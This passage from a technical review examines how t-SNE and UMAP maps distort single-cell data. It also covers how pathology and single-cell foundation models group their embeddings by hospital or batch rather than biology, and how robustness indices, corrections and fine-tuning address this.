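where d is the distance between two cells and the sum runs over all cells other than i. The program chooses the width σᵢ separately for each cell, so that every cell has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity. Averaging the scores in both directions and dividing by the number of cells gives each pair a value Pᵢⱼ, and these values add up to 1.

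Distances on the map get similar scores, Qᵢⱼ, which are proportional to 1/(1 + squared distance) and also add up to 1. The program moves the dots to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ/Qᵢⱼ)

The sum is large when close neighbours in the data (high P) lie far apart on the map (low Q). Pairs that are far apart in the data have a P of almost 0, so they add almost nothing to the sum directly. They matter only because the Q values must add up to 1, which pushes dots apart in general. The sum therefore changes little whether two unrelated groups end up side by side or at opposite edges of the map.

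Adding the same constant to every squared distance also leaves P unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. Suppose two cells lie at squared distances of 1 and 4 from a third, so one is twice as far away as the other. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes these to 101 and 104, so one is now only 1.5 percent farther away than the other, but t-SNE draws the same map.

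Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that any t-SNE map with clear clusters could also have come from data whose clusters are barely separated. They built such a dataset to match a real set of 2,638 blood cells, and its map was essentially indistinguishable from the original's. The property is also useful, because independent noise in thousands of genes adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and a uniform addition does not change the map.

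UMAP works in a similar way. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods as systems of forces in which neighbours attract each other and all dots repel each other. UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its islands are tighter. The size of an island may not reflect how spread out the original data are. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă, 2026) reports a test in which UMAP drew two groups of 500 points as islands of similar size, although one group was ten times as spread out as the other.

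The starting positions also matter, because both programs improve the map in small steps and stop when no small step helps. With UMAP's default start, Sankaran and colleagues' map of blood cells placed the natural killer cells next to the T cells, another kind of immune cell. A random start split the natural killer cells into groups on opposite sides of other cell types, although the groups shared many neighbours in the data.

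### What biologists read from the maps

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, describe four things biologists use the maps to judge: whether cells from different experiments mix, whether cell types are distinct and which are related, how a treatment changes the numbers of cells, and how one type of cell develops into another. They say that apparent relationships between cell types led to an error about severe COVID-19, the disputed claim that antibody-producing cells turn into a different kind of immune cell.

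They first tested whether cells keep their neighbours on the map. For each cell, they compared its 30 nearest neighbours in the gene data with its 30 nearest neighbours on the map, using the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of cells across the two lists that appear on only one of them. If the lists share 10 cells, they contain 50 different cells between them, 40 of which appear on only one list, so the distance is 40/50 = 0.8.

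The average for t-SNE and UMAP was consistently above 0.7, so a typical cell kept fewer than 14 of its 30 neighbours. That is far more than chance, since two random lists of 30 from a dataset of 10,000 cells would share about 0.1 cells. Some of the loss came from the earlier PCA step, which changed many neighbours, particularly in the larger datasets.

The maps also preserved relations between cell types poorly. For each type, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types by distance, and the rankings on the maps had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the gene data. They also picked small groups of cells that were all equally close to one another, and other groups whose cells were all equally far apart. A UMAP map scattered both kinds of group in the same way.

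Another test used two sets of pancreas cells measured with different techniques. MNN and Scanorama, two programs that merge such datasets, mixed the cells to a similar extent in the merged gene data. On the UMAP maps, however, the cells looked well mixed after MNN and unmixed after Scanorama. Anyone choosing between the programs from the maps would have preferred MNN for no good reason. Counting neighbours in the merged data measures the mixing without a map, much as pathologists can compare the number of same-class neighbours with the number from the same hospital.

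The number of neighbours the user selects also affected the conclusions. With one setting, maps of mouse embryos grown inside and outside the womb showed some groups of cells that seemed to exist in only one of the two conditions. These groups disappeared with another setting.

Chari and Pachter made the elephant with Picasso, a neural network they trained to arrange cells in any chosen shape while preserving some of the distances between them. They measured how well the map preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. On three datasets, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, and better on the spread within types.

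### Are 1,842 dimensions necessary?

Chari and Pachter also offer a theoretical argument. To keep all distances among 10,000 cells within 20 percent, they write, would require at least 1,842 dimensions. The number matches the formula 8 ln(n)/ε², with n = 10,000 cells and an error of ε = 0.2:

8 × 9.21 / 0.04 = 1,842

This formula comes from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which gives a number of dimensions sufficient for any set of n points. Rojo and Nguyen (2010), in *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, state the condition as k ≥ 24 ln(n)/(3ε² − 2ε³), which gives 2,126 dimensions in this case, or 1,842 without the small cubic term. They then lower the bound by 13 to 30 percent, so the formula does not give the minimum.

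Some datasets need far fewer dimensions. Sankaran and colleagues' blood-cell data cover 1,838 genes, so 1,838 dimensions preserve every distance exactly, no matter how many cells there are. If all the cells lay on a flat plane in this 1,838-dimensional space, two dimensions would be enough.

Some data have also been proven to need many dimensions, but the proofs concern the worst case. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, constructed sets of points for which no method can do much better than the lemma. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, completed the worst-case answer up to a constant factor. Neither result implies that 10,000 real cells need at least 1,842 dimensions.

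The broader claim, that two dimensions are too few, is much better supported. On a flat page, at most three dots can all be the same distance apart. Four dots come closest to this in a square, whose diagonals are 41 percent longer than its sides. In the groups of cells that Chari and Pachter measured, flattening increased the ratio of the longest to the shortest distance by a factor of 4 to 200.

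Preserving only which cells are neighbours is also difficult. Suppose a cell has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of one another. On a page, at most five dots can lie less than a centimetre from a central dot while staying at least a centimetre from each other, so a map that places all six neighbours that close to the cell must also place some of them that close to each other.

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) proved in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that for nearly all possible patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed to preserve the pattern grows with the logarithm of the number of points. Simple patterns such as chains and rings are exceptions. Real cells do not have random patterns of neighbours, so the theorem cannot show how bad a particular map is, but the researchers reached a similar result for random patterns with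 clear clusters.

### The reply

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the elephant comparison and got the same scores. They object that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. A map can put the centres of the cell types in roughly the right places while the types overlap too much to tell apart, as happened in the elephant.

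They therefore added measures of neighbours and classes, using each cell's 10 nearest neighbours. Neighbour accuracy is how often a cell's neighbours on the map belong to its own class. Neighbour recall is the share of a cell's neighbours in the gene data that are still its neighbours on the map.

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and two-dimensional PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour accuracy | Above 90% | Below 62% |
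| Neighbour recall | Between 15% and 40% | Below 5% |

The recall figures broadly agree with Chari and Pachter's. If a cell keeps 4 of its 10 neighbours, the two lists together contain 16 different cells, and the Jaccard distance is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. Both sides therefore found that the maps lose most of a cell's exact neighbours.

A map can have high accuracy and low recall because a cell type may include hundreds of cells. If a map replaces all 10 neighbours of a T cell with 10 other T cells, recall is 0 and accuracy is 100 percent. This would not mislead a biologist who wants to see which cells are T cells, but it could for one who is tracing how T cells develop, because that depends on the order of cells within the group.

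Lause and colleagues also used the silhouette coefficient, which measures how separate the classes are. For one cell it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other cells of its own class and b is the average distance to the cells of the nearest other class. With a = 2 and b = 8, s is 0.75. A value near 0 means that the classes touch, and a negative value means that the cell is closer to another class than to its own. The average over all cells was more than 0.3 higher for t-SNE and UMAP than for the elephant and PCA.

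The silhouette was also much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the gene data. Lause and colleagues suggest that distances in thousands of dimensions are a poor guide and that a map perhaps should not preserve them. But the impostor dataset shows that a t-SNE map can also exaggerate how separate the classes are. If all distances are 2 within a class and 8 between classes, adding 1,000 to every squared distance lowers the silhouette in the data from 0.75 to 0.03 without changing the map. A high silhouette on the map therefore shows that the map separates the classes, but not how separate they are in the data.

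The reply by Lause and colleagues refutes the claim that t-SNE and UMAP maps are as arbitrary as an elephant-shaped map. But the elephant-shaped map preserved the distances between clusters about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, so the reply doesn't show that those distances are reliable. Lause and colleagues chose to answer only the elephant argument, and their reply doesn't address Chari and Pachter's findings about mixed datasets and changing settings.

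### When the labels come from clustering

Neighbour accuracy and the silhouette coefficient require a class for every cell. In all three datasets, the classes came from the original studies, which had found them by clustering the cells. Lause and colleagues acknowledge that such classes may not be the true ones and could bias the comparison.

Comparing the map with the clusters is circular because, as Chari and Pachter point out, the standard software packages Scanpy and Seurat build one list of neighbours for all cells and use it for both clustering and mapping. Suppose a laboratory processes half of its cells on Monday and the other half on Friday, and the delay changes the activity of many genes. Monday's cells will mostly have other Monday cells as neighbours. The clustering program will then find two classes, the map will show two islands, and neighbour accuracy will be close to 100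 percent, even if all the cells are of one type.

To avoid this problem, Lause and colleagues simulated cells with known classes, based on data from one of the mouse embryo studies. t-SNE and UMAP again separated the classes, while the elephant and PCA did not. This shows that the maps can reveal classes that exist. Because the researchers built the classes into the data, the simulation cannot show how often an island appears where there is no class.

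One of Chari and Pachter's datasets had independent labels. It contained nerve stem cells, each given one of 96 drug combinations, which was recorded by a DNA barcode. They predicted each cell's treatment from its 50 nearest neighbours, and the predictions were worse on the two-dimensional maps than in higher dimensions. They found the same for cell types in three other datasets. Lause and colleagues, by contrast, found that predictions from neighbours were as accurate on the maps as in the gene data, or more so. The two teams used different numbers of neighbours and only partly similar data, so their results do not directly contradict each other. The barcodes are the stronger evidence, however, because they do not come from gene activity.

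### Where the two sides agree

Both sides agree that the maps distort distances, that nobody should use the two-dimensional coordinates for further calculations, and that a cluster seen on a map needs confirmation in the original data. Lause and colleagues still recommend the maps for forming hypotheses and catching errors. Chari and Pachter consider them counterproductive even for these uses, because a user cannot tell which features are real without first doing the analysis that the map was supposed to guide. They would rather treat the maps as cartoons to draw after the analysis.

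The review by de Bodt and colleagues sides mostly with the defenders. Its 21 authors include Kobak and one of the inventors of UMAP. They report that maps have led them to unexpected findings, such as clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. But they warn that the distances between islands have no reliable meaning, and they say researchers should always test a hypothesis independently of the map. They also recommend removing the tick marks from the axes, since these suggest that readers can measure distances.

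In one of their examples, a map of human genomes may place a child with parents from two continents inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two clusters. In another, t-SNE and UMAP split cells from laboratory-grown brain tissue into separate clusters, even though the cells develop gradually, which two other methods showed.

Finding genes that differ between a cluster and its neighbours is not enough to confirm the cluster. A clustering program separates cells into groups that differ, so some genes will differ even if it has divided a uniform population at random places. A better test is whether the same groups appear in new cells or match something measured separately, such as the drug barcodes.

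### Tools that flag distorted regions

Several recent programs show users which parts of a map to distrust. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024) describes one that gives every cell a reliability score. For each cell, the program lists the half of all cells that are nearest in the data, from nearest to farthest, and records how far away each one is on the map. It then makes a second list of map distances for the half that are nearest on the map, again from nearest to farthest. The score is the correlation between the two lists. If the map has kept the order of the neighbours, the distances in both lists rise together and the score is high.

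For comparison, scDEED shuffles each gene's values among the cells, which destroys all real relations, and then maps the shuffled data. It labels a cell dubious if its score is at or below the 5th percentile of scores from the shuffled data.

Xia and colleagues tested this on 24,985 cells from *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal. The published t-SNE map used a perplexity of 40, and 4.77 percent of its cells were dubious. The dubious cells included one of two islands of the same type of nerve cell, although gene activity in the two islands was nearly indistinguishable. With a perplexity of 230, only 0.51 percent of cells were dubious, and the two islands merged.

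A higher perplexity does not remove every distortion. Sankaran and colleagues mapped 2,000 of the *Hydra* cells with their own program. It draws an ellipse at each cell to show how the map has stretched the data there, and links cells to neighbours that the map has moved far away. With a perplexity of 80, the map exaggerated the gaps between the main cell types. With 500, the gaps were more realistic, but the map placed some neighbours at opposite edges. They conclude that different maps can be reliable in different regions, which a single count of dubious cells would not reveal.

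*A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) instead changes the data slightly and redraws the map. t-SNE generally preserved neighbours better than UMAP, but both were sensitive to the changes. When the researchers resampled the data, the two methods had similar average scores for preserving neighbours, but distances varied much more on the UMAP maps, so an average score can miss an unstable layout.

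These programs compare a map with its input data, usually taken after the PCA step, so they cannot detect a fault in the data. In the example of the two processing days, Monday's and Friday's islands could pass all these tests, because the cells in each island are neighbours in the data.

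## Pathology embeddings that group tissue images by hospital

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which a laboratory stains and a scanner turns into large digital images called slides. Laboratories cut and stain tissue in slightly different ways, and scanners differ in resolution, compression and image processing, so slides can look different for reasons unrelated to the patient's disease. In one public collection, the slides from one Dutch hospital are visibly more purple than those from another.

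Foundation models for pathology turn small square patches of a slide into embeddings. Most learn from millions of patches without diagnoses, and this training favours any recurring pattern, including the colours of a particular stain. If a scientist clusters tumour embeddings to look for new subtypes, the clusters may therefore correspond to hospitals instead.

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) clustered the embeddings that the model Phikon-v2 produced for lymph-node patches from five Dutch hospitals. They measured how closely the clusters matched the patches' hospitals and whether the patches contained cancer, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The scores were 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for cancer. On a two-dimensional plot, patches from three hospitals with the same type of scanner formed a single cloud,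 while patches from the other two, each with a different scanner, formed their own.

### Neighbours of the same cancer type or the same centre

The cell clusters in the previous section mostly lacked independent labels. Tissue patches are often labelled with both a diagnosis and a medical centre, so researchers can measure which of the two the embeddings group them by. This works only if diagnoses are mixed across centres. In The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, each site code belongs to one institution and one cancer type, so any feature that identifies the code also identifies the diagnosis.

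de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, therefore selected five cancer types and five centres from TCGA that overlapped in 20 of the 25 possible combinations. They took ten slides from each combination and ten patches from each slide, 2,000 patches in all. For each of ten foundation models, they found the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch and calculated a robustness index:

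R = Σᵢ Σⱼ [yⱼ = yᵢ] / Σᵢ Σⱼ [cⱼ = cᵢ]

Here j runs over the neighbours of patch i, y is the cancer type and c is the centre. Each bracket is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. If 9 of a patch's neighbours share its cancer type and 12 share its centre, that patch alone would give 9/12, or 0.75. A neighbour that shares both counts in both totals.

Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, UNI 0.88, and Virchow and UNI2-h 0.93. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, at 1.2.

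The meaning of a score of 1 depends on how common the labels are. In this dataset, the five cancer types have 500, 500, 400, 300 and 300 patches, and so do the five centres. Two random patches are as likely to share a cancer type as a centre (21 percent), so randomly chosen neighbours would give a score of about 1. A model that grouped the patches perfectly by cancer type and ignored the centre would score about 4, because a quarter of its neighbours would still come from the same centre by chance. On this scale, Virchow2's score of 1.2 means that it groups patches only slightly more by cancer type than by centre.

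With ten equally common cancer types and two equally common centres, random neighbours would give an index of 10/50, or 0.2. With two types and ten centres, the index would be 5. The index can therefore compare models on one dataset, but its values are not comparable across datasets.

Patches from the same slide also pull the index towards 1, because they always share both cancer type and centre. Suppose that 20 of a patch's neighbours from other slides share its cancer type and 30 share its centre, a ratio of 0.67. Adding the nine other patches from its own slide raises the ratio to 29/39, or 0.74.

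### Same-centre confounders

A simple classifier trained on the Phikon-v2 embeddings identified the source medical centre for 99.3 percent of patches and the cancer type for 83.0 percent. The embeddings therefore contain information about the centre, but a probe cannot show whether that information affects a diagnosis.

To test this, de Jong and colleagues examined the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. Each error can be traced to the specific neighbours that caused it. They limited the analysis to breast and colon cancer, the two types with patches from all five centres. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch.

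The share was higher for every model. For Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre in more than 95 percent of cases. A colon patch was typically misclassified because it lay close to breast patches from its own centre. De Jong and colleagues call these neighbours same-centre confounders.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Phikon-v2 classified cancer type with 83.0 percent accuracy, higher than the 78.6 percent for a version of Virchow2, the most robust model. But the test patches came from the same five centres as the training patches, so the result may not hold at other centres.

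### PathoROB and its different index

De Jong then worked with Jonah Kömen and others on a larger public benchmark, PathoROB, described in "Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology" (2026). The benchmark covers about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where some of them work. The researchers could predict a patch's hospital from the embeddings of 20 foundation models with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

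PathoROB's main score is also called the robustness index, but its definition is different. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give it as

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours that have the same biological class but come from another centre, and OS is the number that have a different class but come from the same centre. The index excludes neighbours that match on both class and centre or on neither, as well as patches from the same slide. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a value above 0.5 means that more of the counted neighbours match on class than on centre.

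Converting one index into the other requires knowing how many neighbours share both labels. In the example with 9 same-class and 12 same-centre neighbours, the old index is 0.75 however many share both. If 5 do, SO is 4, OS is 7, and the new index is 4/11, or 0.36. If 8 do, SO is 1, OS is 4, and the new index is 1/5, or 0.20.

The index still depends on label frequencies. With two equally common classes and two equally common centres, random neighbours give an index of 0.5. One of PathoROB's datasets has six classes of tissue from three centres, so a random neighbour has a 2/18 chance of counting towards SO (same class, other centre) and a 5/18 chance of counting towards OS (other class, same centre). The expected index is therefore 2/7, or 0.29. Averaging the index over several datasets, as PathoROB does, combines scores with different chance levels.

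In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and models trained on more data tended to score higher. The average can hide large differences between models. Among the six models that *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) compares on the Camelyon dataset of lymph nodes, Phikon-v2 scored 0.019 and Virchow2 scored 0.806. Li and colleagues' own model, HERO, averaged 0.892 over three datasets after training on about 575,000 slides from one laboratory, while Virchow2 averaged 0.861 after training on 3.1 million, so more slides are evidently not the only way to a higher score. Li and colleagues balanced the types of tissue in the training data and randomly varied the stain colours, but did not isolate the effect of either.

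### Measuring a margin for every patch

Grisi and colleagues found that PathoROB's index uses only part of the data. On Camelyon, it uses the 11 nearest neighbours of each patch, which often share both its class and its hospital. The calculation excludes such patches. Only 10 to 46 percent of patches contributed, depending on the model, so different models were scored on different patches.

Their alternative, CRoMa, searches as far as necessary. For each patch, it finds the five nearest patches of the same class from other centres and the five nearest of another class from the same centre. If the average distances to these two groups are d(SO) and d(OS), the margin is

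(d(OS) − d(SO)) / (d(OS) + d(SO))

With d(SO) = 0.2 and d(OS) = 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A positive margin means the patch lies closer to tissue with matching biology than to other tissue from its own centre.

On Camelyon, the median margin was positive for 13 of 20 models and ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH. Even for Virchow2, 12.9 percent of patches had a margin of zero or less, compared with 99.3 percent for Hibou-L. A scientist interested in a rare type of tissue would need to know whether patches of that tissue were among these low-margin patches, which an average score cannot show.

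The new ranking of the models was very similar to the old one (rank correlation 0.95), so the margin's main advantage is that it shows which patches a model places badly. Both measures require a label for the confounder, so neither can reveal a signature that nobody has recorded.

DINOv2-B, a model trained on ordinary photographs, had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models, but it was the worst at telling tumour from normal tissue. A model can score well for robustness partly because it captures less information about the slides overall, so the index needs to be reported with a measure of biological accuracy.

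### Recolouring slides and correcting embeddings

Stain normalisation recolours every image to match a reference. It addresses only colour, but scanners also affect sharpness and compression. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) reports that embeddings often retain information about the hospital after normalisation.

Recolouring can also remove useful information. *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer* tested classifiers of tumour subtypes on 289 cases from Erlangen, a source not used in training. With the UNI model, the average AUROC was 0.761 on the original images and 0.688 after a standard method of stain normalisation. With CTransPath, it fell from 0.753 to 0.701.

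ComBat, a common batch-correction method, estimates how each hospital shifts and scales the embedding values, then reverses those changes. But hospitals may also differ in their patients, and the correction can remove part of that difference too. Suppose a malignant slide scores 1 and a benign slide 0 on some feature, and hospital B's stain adds 2. If a quarter of hospital A's slides and three quarters of hospital B's are malignant, the hospital averages are 0.25 and 2.75. Making the averages equal removes a difference of 2.5, of which only 2 came from the stain. A benign slide from A and a malignant one from B then differ by 0.5 instead of 1. ComBat is designed to preserve biological differences, but it must first separate them from the effects of the stain.

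Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested ComBat in 48 combinations of model, dataset and classifier. They scored each combination by its average accuracy over training sets that varied in how strongly the diagnosis was linked to the hospital. ComBat lowered this score in 34 combinations and raised it in 14, with an average change of −0.63 percentage points. It often raised the score on lymph nodes and almost always lowered it on breast cancer slides from TCGA.

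The PathoROB results were more favourable. BIFOLD reports that such corrections substantially reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors without retraining the foundation model. Ebbert and Della Corte, however, report that even stain normalisation and batch correction together did not eliminate the drops in performance. Both results can hold if a correction's success depends on the dataset, but they give no reason to assume that corrected embeddings contain no information about the hospital.

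### Fine-tuning the model itself

Fine-tuning changes the foundation model instead of its inputs or outputs. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes one such method, SPECTRA. SPECTRA uses PLISM, a public dataset in which researchers stained neighbouring slices of the same tissue in 13 ways and scanned each on seven scanners, giving 91 versions of each of 16,278 matching locations.

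In each training step, SPECTRA takes one patch from one version and 900 from another, only one of which shows the same location. Training pulls the matching pair together and pushes the other 899 patches away. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so recognising the stain or scanner cannot help the model find the match. The method needs no diagnoses and adds adapters that amount to less than 5 percent of the model's parameters.

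Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten models for the same purpose. The table shows PathoROB's average index for the five models that both teams fine-tuned.

| Model | Before | After, Filiot and colleagues | After, SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

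Fine-tuning also changed the clusters in the lymph-node example. The agreement of Phikon-v2's clusters with the hospitals fell from 0.46 to 0.01, and their agreement with cancer rose from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning. A scientist who clustered the same patches before and after would have concluded first that the main groups reflected hospital, and then that they reflected cancer.

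Making the models more robust has reduced accuracy only slightly so far, at least on standard tasks. Filiot and colleagues report "no observed trade-off" between robustness and performance, which holds for most of their combined scores, although some individual scores fell. On a set of patch-classification tasks, a simple classifier's average score fell from 86.3 to 85.5 percent for UNI2-h and from 83.5 to 82.4 percent for a smaller model, H0-mini. With SPECTRA, the share of neighbours with the same class fell by 0.01 to 0.03 on TCGA for all seven models tested, and the confidence estimates of several models became less accurate. Accuracy on PathoROB's classification tasks hardly changed, and both teams improved the average prediction of gene activity from tissue for nearly every model.

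The index may slightly overstate the gains, because the SPECTRA team used PathoROB's index to decide which stage of training to keep. A better test used stains and scanners left out of the fine-tuning. When the models had to find the matching location among 256 candidates from another scanner, their success rates rose from 75–98 percent to over 99 percent. Across stains, the rates rose from 56–83 percent to 88–93 percent. The SPECTRA paper notes that, as of September 2026, Filiot and colleagues had not published their training method, so others could use the two models they released but not repeat the procedure.

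### Is the signature harmless if a classifier ignores it?

De Jong and colleagues consider an objection to this line of work. Stains and scanners change the images, so perhaps a good representation should record those differences, and a classifier trained on the embeddings can learn to use only the numbers that describe disease.

Some of the evidence supports this. Hibou-L grouped the Camelyon patches by hospital more strongly than any other model, yet a nearest-neighbour classifier built on it distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 97 percent accuracy. This is possible because the two kinds of tissue also form separate groups within each hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte found something similar for single slides when they tested seven models on nine prostate slides from one hospital. HistoEncoder, the model that best graded the cancer in a slide left out of training, also had the embeddings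 that most clearly revealed which slide a patch came from.

*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) compares a trained classifier with one that assigns each slide to the class whose average it most resembles. Both classifiers tended to be less accurate with models that grouped images more strongly by hospital, but the correlation was slightly weaker for the trained classifier. With the GPFM model, the trained classifier reached 81 percent accuracy and the simpler one 62 percent. Training therefore seems to help a classifier ignore the hospital, though eight models are too few to show by how much.

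De Jong and colleagues answer that the numbers describing the hospital and the disease probably overlap, so a classifier cannot discard one without losing some of the other. They also found that a trained classifier more often misclassified the patches that the nearest-neighbour method had misclassified because of their hospital. This is weak evidence, because a patch that shows little recognisable tissue would be hard for both methods to classify.

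Experiments that control the training data are more informative. Carretero and colleagues varied the link between diagnosis and hospital while keeping the number of training slides fixed. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when each hospital supplies slides of only one diagnosis. For example, V is 0.5 when hospital A supplies 75 of 100 benign slides and 25 of 100 malignant ones, and hospital B supplies the rest. V was always 0 in the test slides. Across six foundation models and four datasets, accuracy generally fell as V rose in training. Most classifiers became much less accurate, but CONCH and KEEP, two models trained with text, lost little accuracy on breast cancer.

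Grisi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 20 models and compared the losses with the models' margins. Models with higher median margins lost less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. The correlations were weaker on patches from new centres, at 0.64 to 0.85. These weaker correlations are the more useful guide, because on two of the datasets the first test used the same patches that were used to calculate the margins. PathoROB's index predicted the losses about as well as the margin did.

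The objection therefore holds when diagnosis and hospital are unrelated in the training data, but it weakens as the link between them grows. At a V of 1, a classifier cannot learn from the training data which of the two to use, just as it is impossible to tell which of two genes matters from data in which they are always equal. The chest X-rays from two collections were close to this case.

The objection gives little reassurance to a scientist who clusters embeddings to discover new groups, even when V is 0. Clustering has no diagnoses to learn from, so it can't learn which differences to ignore and separates the patches by whichever are largest. The scientist can at least check whether each cluster contains patches from several hospitals, scanners and patients. A cluster confined to one hospital may still be a real group, since hospitals treat different patients. Rescanning some of its slides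 on another hospital's scanner would show whether the scanner is responsible, and restaining neighbouring slices of the same tissue would show whether the stain is.

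## Single-cell models: attention and internal features tested against gene perturbations

Foundation models for single cells can also group their data by laboratory instead of by biology. Their developers hope to use them to learn which genes control others, as well as which cells are alike. Mapping this control in the laboratory means silencing genes one at a time and measuring the effect on all the rest. A model trained on millions of cells might already contain part of this map.

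scGPT and Geneformer are the usual test cases. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* places both among the top three of eleven such models for performance and ease of use. In *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Christina Theodoris, one of Geneformer's developers, credits it with a "fundamental understanding of gene network dynamics". She reports that it led her team to a new transcription factor in heart muscle cells, which they confirmed in experiments on cells. This shows that the model can suggest useful experiments, but it does not show where in the model any knowledge of gene control might be.

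### Genes as words

*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* explains that most single-cell models treat a cell as a set of genes, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. Geneformer receives a list of the cell's genes, ordered by how active each one is compared with its usual level. scGPT receives each gene along with which of 50 bins its activity falls into. During training, the models learn to fill in hidden genes or activity levels from the rest.

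Both models are transformers, which pass information between genes through a mechanism called attention. The weight that gene i gives to gene j is

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where the model computes two lists of d numbers, q and k, for each gene, and the sum runs over all genes in the cell. If the scaled products for three genes are 2, 1 and 1, the weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The model then updates its representation of gene i with a weighted average of information from the other genes. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

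Averaging the attention weights over heads and cells gives one score for each pair of genes, or edge. Biologists have used high scores as evidence that one gene regulates the other. But training rewards the model for using any gene that helps predict another, even if a third gene controls both.

### Cell embeddings without further training

Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, first ran a simpler test of whether the models' embeddings group cells by type. They used the embeddings without any further training (zero-shot), as a biologist would have to when the cell types are unknown. Their five datasets came from human blood, pancreas and other tissues.

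They compared the embeddings with the activity of the 2,000 most variable genes, which needs no model, and with Harmony and scVI, two established programs for combining single-cell data. The main score averaged the silhouette coefficient and two measures of how well computed clusters matched the known cell types. Both foundation models generally did worse than all three alternatives, except on one set of about 12,000 blood cells, where scGPT did best.

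The pancreas data came from five sources, and Geneformer's embeddings grouped the cells mainly by source. Across all five datasets, source or batch explained a larger share of the variation in the embeddings than in the original measurements. The list of variable genes scored best on mixing batches.

The comparison favored Harmony and scVI, because Kedzierska and colleagues trained them on each dataset and gave them each cell's batch label. The foundation models had neither advantage. Selecting variable genes also does not use batch labels, but it still did better than the foundation models. It may have had a different advantage if the cell-type labels came from clustering variable genes.

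Kedzierska and colleagues also ran scGPT with random weights. The trained versions had a higher median score, so training helped. More data did not always help, because the version trained on 33 million cells from many tissues scored slightly lower than the one trained on 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells. scGPT was also poor at its training task of predicting gene activity. Without its embedding of the whole cell, it was less accurate than a method that always guessed the average.

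Later results are similar. *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* reports that selecting 2,000 variable genes and applying PCA often matched or beat the newer models used zero-shot. The models' embeddings were more useful when only one cell of each type was labelled, and many then outperformed raw gene activity.

### Attention compared with a gene's variance

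A model with poor cell embeddings may still contain useful information about genes elsewhere. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested the attention edges against experiments on K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. The experiments used CRISPR interference to lower the activity of one gene at a time, then measured the other genes.

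For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 other genes by their edge with it and checked whether the genes that changed were near the top. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a gene that changed ranks above one that did not. Over 280 silenced genes, attention edges from Geneformer's layer 13, which Kendiukhov had chosen in advance using brain data, scored 0.704. The plain correlation between two genes' activity in untreated cells scored 0.703.

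Much simpler scores did better than both. Ranking genes by variance alone gave an AUROC of 0.881, and ranking them by average activity or by the share of cells in which they go undetected also gave AUROCs above 0.8.

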